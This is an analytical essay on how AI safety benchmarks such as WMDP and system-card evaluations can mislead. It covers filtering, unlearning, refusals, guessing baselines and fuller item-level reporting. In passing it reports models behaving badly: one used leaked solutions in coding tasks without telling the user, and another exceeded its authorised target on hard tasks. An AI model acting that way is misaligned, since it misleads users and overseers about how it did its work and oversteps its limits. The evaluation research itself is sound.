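O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of identical design, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch to test whether filtering the training data keeps a model ignorant of dangerous biology. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the model with the strongest filter, they dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

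To find questions with shortcuts, the researchers gave three other models only the answer options. These models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice the chance rate. The researchers then removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly, leaving a "robust" subset of 868. Requiring all three to be correct makes it unlikely that a good question is removed by luck, since three random guessers would all be right on only about 20 of the 1,273 questions.

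The rule also leaves some shortcuts in place. Based on the published totals, the three models score about 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining questions without seeing them. A model that lacks the knowledge could therefore score somewhat above 25% even on the robust subset.

The researchers also made a *cloze* version, which gives the model the question without the answer options. They calculated the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. They removed 197 questions that make sense only with visible options, leaving 1,076.

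| Questions | Unfiltered model | Model with the strongest filter | Share of the above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 46% |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 50% |
| 868 robust questions | 42.97% | 35.37% | 42% |
| 1,076 cloze questions | 36.34% | 24.44% | All |

The last column is calculated from the other two, taking chance as 25%. The cloze result suggests that the filter removed all the knowledge the test could detect. From the full test alone, a reader could easily conclude that the filter left about half of the knowledge in place, because the filtered model scores 15 points above chance.

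Dropping the shortcut questions hardly changes the estimate of how much the filter removed. Filtering also halved the above-chance score on the shortcut questions. If models answered these only from cues such as length, removing biology texts from the training data should have made little difference. Some of the shortcuts, such as recognising which of four statements is true, must therefore depend on biological knowledge. Reconstructing the missing question, which *BenchMarker* treats as legitimate, would also draw on that knowledge.

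### What the gap between formats implies

On the robust subset, the filtered model scores 10 points above chance, but on the cloze version it scores at chance. One likely reason is that seeing the answer options lets a model rule some out using general biology, which the filter mostly didn't remove. This explanation also fits what happened when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by altering their internal activity, which raised multiple-choice scores but not cloze scores. They suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

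But the cloze format can also miss knowledge that a model has. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65% on the robust subset and 46% on the cloze version. Gemma-3 4B beat the unfiltered model by about 9 points on the robust subset, but both scored 36% on the cloze version. The two sets of questions differ, so format may not explain all of the gap between the results. Still, a model that scores at chance on the cloze version may have some of the knowledge being tested.

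Chance isn't necessarily 25% in the cloze format either, because a model with no relevant knowledge doesn't choose at random. It favours whichever answer reads most naturally to it. Take two options from the cannon item, with invented log probabilities:

| Option | Words | Total log probability | Average per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep the iron cold | 5 | −15.0 | −3.0 |
| To draw out the salt before the iron dries and cracks | 11 | −27.5 | −2.5 |

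The short option scores higher without an adjustment for length, as short options usually do, because each extra word lowers the total. The long option scores higher with the adjustment because words late in a phrase are often easy to predict. Neither result requires any knowledge of iron. A model with no knowledge of biology would score over 40% on WMDP's biology questions if it always favoured the longest answer for this reason, and could score well below 25% if it favoured the shortest.

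The tester can measure this default by scoring the models on the same options after removing the question or swapping in an unrelated one. If this baseline were 20%, the general correction for guessing would convert the filtered model's score of 24% to an estimated 5% of answers known, and the unfiltered model's 36% to about 20%. If the baseline were 24%, the filtered model's estimate would be essentially zero.

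### Whether the knowledge is gone

A low score supports the claim that knowledge was removed only if a model that still had the knowledge could have shown it. O'Brien and colleagues ran two checks. First, they trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice documents, in case the filter had removed practice with that format. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust subset, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap between them.

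They wrote a separate test of 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, so they could understand such questions and were willing to answer them. This is good evidence that their low scores without the passage came from ignorance. It also means filtering offers little protection if a model can look the information up.

*Circuit breaking*, a different safeguard, trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous topics. Models with this safeguard did badly even when given the answer. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly restored their scores, while the filtered models' scores stayed low. The filtered models also regained little of the knowledge after 10,000 steps of training on relevant scientific papers. The two safeguards had looked about equally effective before these tests, but circuit breaking had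 mostly hidden the knowledge.

Unlearning can also lower a score by giving the model a new default answer. After Farrell and colleagues applied a standard unlearning method to gemma-2b-it, it answered A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. They suggest that a perfectly unlearned model should be right in no more than 6 of the 24 possible orders of a question's four options. But a model that always answers A would meet this standard even if it still knew every answer, because the correct option comes first in exactly 6 of those orders. Testers should therefore report how often an unlearned model picks each letter, and test its knowledge in another format.

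### How newer tests limit guessing

Several newer biology tests use *multiple-response* items, in which any number of statements may be correct and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 200 questions with four to ten statements each. Picking a set of statements at random has a 1 in 15 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,023 chance with ten.

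Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam, the company's first open-weight model, a score of 48.5% on this test. The median expert scored 33% on questions chosen to match their expertise. Exact scoring understates what both know. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, Beam would have judged about 87% of individual statements correctly, and the median expert about 80%.

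Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used both single-answer and multiple-response questions in a private test of laboratory knowledge. Four open models scored 70% to 77% on the single-answer questions and 29% to 42% on the multiple-response ones. The two sets contain different questions, so guessing can't explain the whole drop, but a guess is much less likely to be correct on a multiple-response question.

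Testers can also add an "insufficient information" option, so that a model can decline to answer without refusing. This discourages guessing only if wrong answers carry a penalty. Without a penalty, the tester should at least report how many questions the model attempted and how many of those it got right. Some questions should also lack the necessary information, because otherwise the option is always wrong and a good guesser can ignore it.

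Open-answer tests have no options to choose from. World-Class Biology, another test in Reflection AI's report, requires written answers to research problems, and a jury of three models grades them. In BioLP-Bench, a model must find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. The models in Meta's report scored 13% to 25% on BioLP-Bench, compared with 78% to 86% on WMDP's biology questions.

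Hands-on cyber tests require the model to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text that it could hardly guess. Meta's results suggest that WMDP is a poor substitute for these tests.

| Model | WMDP cyber questions | Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 |

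Ranking these four models by WMDP score would have got the order of their practical results backwards, since the model with the highest score solved the fewest challenges and the one with the lowest solved the most. The differences are small, and all four are well behind today's leading models, so this doesn't show that knowledge and hacking ability are unrelated. Meta counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. That gives full credit for lucky successes, which is reasonable here because a real attacker can also try repeatedly.

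### WMDP in 2026 safety reports

Companies still use WMDP, usually alongside harder tests. Meta's May report covers all three WMDP subjects. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the biology and chemistry questions. Reflection AI instead reports results from four other knowledge tests for biology.

Amazon's results show that WMDP is no longer enough, because an improvement that was clear on two harder tests did not show up on its biology questions. Nova 2.0 Lite and the older Nova 1.0 Pro both scored about 82% on those questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the newer model scored 29% and the older one 15%, while expert virologists averaged 22%. On BioLP-Bench, the newer model scored 24% and the older one 11%.

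Amazon also commissioned a study with nearly 800 participants on how much the model helps people plan attacks. The study placed the model below the company's overall danger threshold but found a meaningful improvement in radiological planning, a subject that WMDP doesn't cover. The company added safeguards in response.

### When a capable model looks ignorant

Making guessing harder can also make a test understate what a model knows. A model that judges 95% of statements correctly will get only about 60% of ten-statement questions entirely right, because one mistake fails the whole question. Minor formatting problems can also lower scores. Reflection AI's instructions showed the answer format with a dollar sign as a placeholder, and some models copied the sign into their answers, so the scoring software treated those answers as missing. The company removed the sign before scoring. Meta had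 a similar problem with two models and used another model to extract their answers.

Refusals are a larger concern with open answers. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two small models WMDP questions with and without the answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, but they refused some of the open ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on the questions they had refused as on the others, so they were not refusing out of ignorance. Mistaking refusals for ignorance matters most with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing.

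If a tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the score measures both knowledge and willingness to answer. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 30. Its accuracy is 40% with refusals counted as errors and 57% with refusals excluded. The 57% figure reflects the model's knowledge only if it would have done equally well on the questions it refused, but a model might refuse mainly where it knows the most. The share it can answer could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, so a report should give all three counts. For World-Class Biology, Reflection AI reports the refusal rate and accuracy both ways. On its multiple-response tests, it counts refusals as errors and doesn't report how many there were.

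Refusals were a small problem on Meta's multiple-choice tests, where gpt-oss-120b refused at most 4% of the questions on any test and the other three models almost never refused. But on the hacking challenges, gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a general strategy without carrying it out. Meta calls these responses possible "soft refusals", which a count of explicit refusals would miss, and suggests that they may help explain why the model solved none of the hardest Cybench challenges. To find out whether the model was unwilling or unable, a tester could give it harmless programming tasks that need the same skills.

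## What a safety benchmark report would show

When a company releases a leading AI model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a long document that describes the model's tests and their results. Outsiders rely heavily on these cards to judge whether a model is safe, so a card needs to give enough detail for readers to tell knowledge or judgement from a default answer. Recent cards include some of the necessary checks, but not for every test.

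### What system cards report now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Version 5.2 followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Three tests in the September card show how much the reporting varies:

| Test | Opposite condition | Interval | Run with the evidence withheld |
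|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Benign requests from the same 16 policy areas | Yes, except where the rate is zero | No |
| BBQ (social bias) | Clear versions of the ambiguous questions | No | Built in, since the ambiguous version lacks the deciding sentence |
| Virology Capabilities Test | No | Yes | No |

For all three, Anthropic gives totals and no results for individual questions.

Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% and refused 0.34% of the benign requests. The low refusal rates on benign requests show that the model doesn't refuse everything.

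It is harder to tell whether the system prompt improved the model's judgement or only made it stricter. If every harmless response counts as a hit, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate rises from about 95% to 99%, which suggests better judgement. But d′, the measure from signal detection theory, is about 5.3 with the prompt, and it would be about the same without the prompt if the model's true refusal rate on benign requests were 0.01% instead of exactly zero. To settle this, a reader would at least need to know how many benign requests the model was tested on without the prompt.

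Some of the failures had little to do with recognising harm. Most of the gap between this model and the earlier Claude Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the new model tended to refuse the explicit request but then add related practical detail. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and a reader who saw only the total score could easily mistake them for oversights.

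On BBQ, Mythos 5.1 got 100% of the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of the clear ones right. Only the clear questions can reveal a habit of answering "can't tell", because that is the correct answer to the ambiguous ones. If models answer "can't tell" whenever they don't use the evidence, the estimated evidence-use rate is about 90% for Mythos 5.1 and 72% for Claude Sonnet 5, although the two models are only 1.4 points apart on the ambiguous questions. Some of the gap in evidence use may come from the settings, because Anthropic turned extended reasoning off for models that allow it.

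The virology score was 58%, compared with an average of 22% for experts. Anthropic had recently updated the software for this test, which reversed the order of two older models. Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but the reversal is a reminder that an interval based on repeated runs leaves out some sources of error. The questions include images, so a run without them would show how many points a model can get from the text alone.

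Rates near 0% or 100% need better confidence intervals than they usually get. On 300 harmful election-related prompts, the model's harmless rate was 99.67% ± 0.66%, a range that extends past 100%. The model refused none of the 300 benign prompts, and Anthropic gives no interval for that result, though the true refusal rate could be as high as about 1%.

OpenAI reports results from a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. A model that gave up immediately would also score 0%, so the figure is most informative alongside the share of possible tasks that the model completed. The number of runs also matters, because no violations in 30 runs would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

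Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. This is the right kind of claim to make, because strictness alone can't produce both improvements.

### One test, reported in full

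Suppose a chemical supplier may sell a restricted pesticide only to customers with a current licence, and wants an AI model to check the orders. A test gives the model 200 orders, each with the customer's record, and the model chooses whether to ship the order, hold it, ship half of it or ask the customer to reorder next month. In 180 of the cases the licence has lapsed, so the correct answer is to hold the order. The model scores 90.5%, and the developer announces that the model judges nine out of ten orders correctly.

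The testers then write the missing twin of each case by changing only the licence date, which gives them 200 matched pairs. They also run each case once with the licence date removed.

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Score on the original test | 90.5% (95% interval: 86% to 94%) |
| Score of a program that holds every order | 90% |
| Score with the licence date withheld | 82.5% (the model held 91% of the orders) |
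| Lapsed licence: correctly held (congruent) | 95% |
| Current licence: correctly shipped (incongruent) | 50% |
| Pair score | 47.5% |
| Evidence-use rate, *u* | 46% (95% interval: 39% to 53%) |
| Original cases that all 12 models in the comparison passed | 141 of 200, all with lapsed licences |
| Median guessing parameter, from a 3PL fitted to 120 other models | 0.86 for lapsed licences, 0.06 for current ones |

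The last item in the report is the table of choices, which covers both versions of all 200 pairs:

| Choice | Licence lapsed | Licence current |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 190 | 98 |
| Ship | 8 | 100 |
| Ship half | 1 | 1 |
| Ask to reorder | 1 | 1 |

Comparing the model with a program that holds every order is the easiest check, because the testers can calculate the program's score from the answer key. The program gets 180 of the original cases right, and the model gets 181. The run without the licence date then confirms that the model holds orders by default.

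The headline score depends heavily on the mix of cases, so the report needs separate scores for the two versions. At a supplier where half the customers had current licences, the same model would be right 72.5% of the time. The program that holds every order has a pair score of zero.

The table of choices makes the estimate of *u* more precise. With four options, the two accuracies alone place *u* between 45% and 50%. The table shows that the model shipped 100 of the orders with current licences and 8 of those with lapsed ones. If the model ignores the date equally often in both versions, and has the same habits when it does, the difference of 92 orders out of 200 is due to the date, so *u* is 46%. Slips could make this estimate slightly too low, but correcting for a slip rate of 3% would raise it to 49% at most.

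The last two rows of the main table describe the test more than the model. The 141 cases that every model passes can't help rank the models, and the program that holds every order also passes all of them. The guessing parameters suggest that weak models in the group of 120 also tend to hold orders, but only the run without the date shows how often the tested model does.

Given these figures, the developer would have to change its announcement to say that the model held 95% of the orders it should have held and shipped half of those it should have shipped, and that the licence date determined its choice in roughly 46% of cases. The original score of 90.5% was correct, but it was almost no evidence that the model could judge orders.

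### Which way the errors run

In the pesticide test, the default answer made the model look safer than it was. In other tests, the main errors can make a model look more dangerous than it is, so testers can't apply the same correction to every test.

| Claim | Errors that favour the claim | Cautious figure for a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks dangerous knowledge | Slips, refusals and awkward answer formats | The highest credible score, with nothing deducted for guessing |
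| The model can tell safe from unsafe | A cautious default, or cues in the wording | The lower end of the interval for *u* |
| The model acts safely in this setting | Too few tests, or tests that are too easy | The upper end of the interval for the failure rate |

In the earlier example, a model got 40 of 100 questions right, got 30 wrong and refused 30, so it might know as many as 70 answers. If the questions have four options, the classical correction puts its knowledge at 30. A company that planned to add safeguards at 50 would add them if it used 70, but release the model without them if it used 30. For a release decision, 70 is safer, while 30 is better for a researcher who wants to show that the model has learned the subject.

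A company that always uses the cautious figure will sometimes restrict a harmless model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm could be, so the practice is easier to defend for biological weapons than for rude jokes.

Anthropic already follows part of this approach. Several of its biology scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. The company treats any virology score at or above the expert average as notable, and the model's 58% is far enough above that average that a modest correction for guessing wouldn't matter. Subtracting everything the model could answer without the images would also be wrong for a release decision, because it would discard virology knowledge that the model has from text.

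In another of the card's tests, the model has to design DNA fragments that would pass a supplier's safety screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria only once, for one of ten pathogens. That success may have been luck, but it is reasonable to count it, as with the hacking challenges. The scoring is a larger problem, because Anthropic warns that the automatic grader can reject designs that might work and pass ones that wouldn't. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

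Human ratings raise the same question about direction. Two chemistry experts gave the model's help a 3 on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third gave it a 0, which may have been because of how that expert used the model. The average of 2 is therefore a poor guide to what the model could do for someone who uses it well. An outside review by MCNAIR points out that Anthropic's conclusion about novel chemical and biological weapons rests mostly on human-run evaluations, which may have involved fewer than ten experts.

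Companies should also choose the cautious figure and the threshold before they see the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the newer model hasn't reached the company's second biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have triggered it. Without an answer, a company can decide after each small increase that the model still hasn't reached the threshold.

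### Results for individual items

Outsiders can't calculate most of these figures from a total score. The 2025 review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues found that many benchmarks lack even the interval in the first row of the table. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues includes reporting the scores of trivial agents. Research on validity gives another reason to publish results item by item.

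Stewart and colleagues divide an argument based on a score into data, a claim and a warrant. For a refusal test, the data are the individual passes and failures, and the claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant is the reason to believe the data support the claim. In this case, it is that one tendency to refuse drives all the results. They argue that a benchmark should establish the warrant before anyone uses its score to compare models.

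Stewart and colleagues could test the warrant for HarmBench because the HELM Safety leaderboard publishes the judges' score for every item. Two language models rated each response on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a response as a pass only if both gave it the top mark. Anyone who finds this too strict can apply a different rule to the same data. The researchers also limit their conclusions to the 81 models in one release of the leaderboard, and reports of IRT parameters should likewise limit their conclusions to the models tested.

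Kearns' work gives another reason to name the group of models. Standard factor models of benchmark scores tend to find one dominant factor that mostly tracks model size, so an ability estimate from a very mixed group may reveal little more than which AI models are large. Kearns' alternative uses size to help estimate several abilities, then uses those abilities to explain the scores while allowing for measurement error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than models based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

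Kearns also suggests that combining many measurements should improve estimates of an ability, even if each benchmark has its own problems. This works when the benchmarks have different errors, but not when the same default, such as refusing, raises the score on all of them.

Item-level results also help identify where the uncertainty comes from. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific tasks, with ten attempts at each. A given model solved about two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from which tasks are in the test, and more attempts at the same 70 would do little to reduce it. The average alone would not show this, because a model that solved every task about half the time could have the same average.

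Checking individual items can also reveal faulty ones. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild an existing program, and hidden tests compare its version with the original. Anthropic first ran the original programs through the tests and dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original scored below 90%. Such a check requires no assumptions about how models guess.

### Objections to fuller reporting

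Fuller reporting takes more work, though testers can calculate much of it from answers they already have: the score of a constant responder, the table of choices and the list of items that every model passed. Adding the reversed twins and a run without the evidence would triple the number of answers in the pesticide test, from 200 to 600. Writing the twins would probably take more work than running them. A developer could write 100 pairs instead of 200, which would widen the interval for *u* to about 36% to 56%. That is imprecise, but still enough to show that the 90.5% was misleading.

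Leaks are a more serious concern, because developers could train on published items, deliberately or not. Models may also use any answers they come across. Anthropic left solutions where Mythos 5.1 could find them in coding tasks, and 70.1% of the time the model used them without telling the user. When its models take Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, with web search, the company blocks websites that discuss the exam. It also reviews the transcripts and marks an answer wrong if the model retrieved it from such a source.

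A developer can avoid most of this risk by publishing the results without the questions. Each row would give an item number, the type of key, the item's twin and every model's answer. Outsiders could recalculate every figure in the pesticide report. But they couldn't confirm that a suspicious key was wrong, so a few independent reviewers would need access to the questions. For tests of dangerous knowledge, the questions may have to stay private anyway.

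A third objection is that more numbers give companies more chances to pick a flattering one. The pesticide developer could advertise the 95% and a critic could quote the 46%, both from the same report. Some readers would also treat *u* as a direct measurement, although it depends on assumptions about how the model behaves when it ignores the evidence. Both problems are real, and the best remedy is probably for the developer to state its claim and choose the main figure in advance, then present the other rows as checks on that claim. Withholding the other rows wouldn't prevent selective reporting, because the developer would still choose which total to publish.

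The last objection is that a safe default may be what the developer wants. A supplier that mainly wants to keep pesticide away from unlicensed buyers may not care whether the model held an order because of the licence date or out of habit. This is a fair point about behaviour, since the claim that the model held 95% of orders with lapsed licences is true whatever the reason and doesn't depend on an estimate of *u*. The report should add that the true failure rate could be as high as 9%, and that the model also failed to ship half of the legitimate orders.

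A claim about behaviour still applies only to the conditions of the test. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.30% of single messages that might signal risk, but responded appropriately throughout only 60% (± 14%) of longer conversations. The two tests are graded differently, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much worse the model gets in longer conversations, but the single-message result clearly doesn't apply to them.

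The claim that the model can recognise an unsafe order is about its judgement, and a safe default doesn't support it. A model is worth using only if it can also tell which orders to ship, because the supplier could use the program that holds everything to stop all the orders with lapsed licences, and the model stops 95% of them.

Judgement also affects how safe the model remains when its default changes. Suppose customers complain about delays, and the developer adjusts the model so that it holds only half of orders when it ignores the licence date. With an evidence-use rate of 46%, the model would hold 73% of orders with lapsed licences, down from 95%. A model with a rate of 90% and the same weaker default would still hold 95%.
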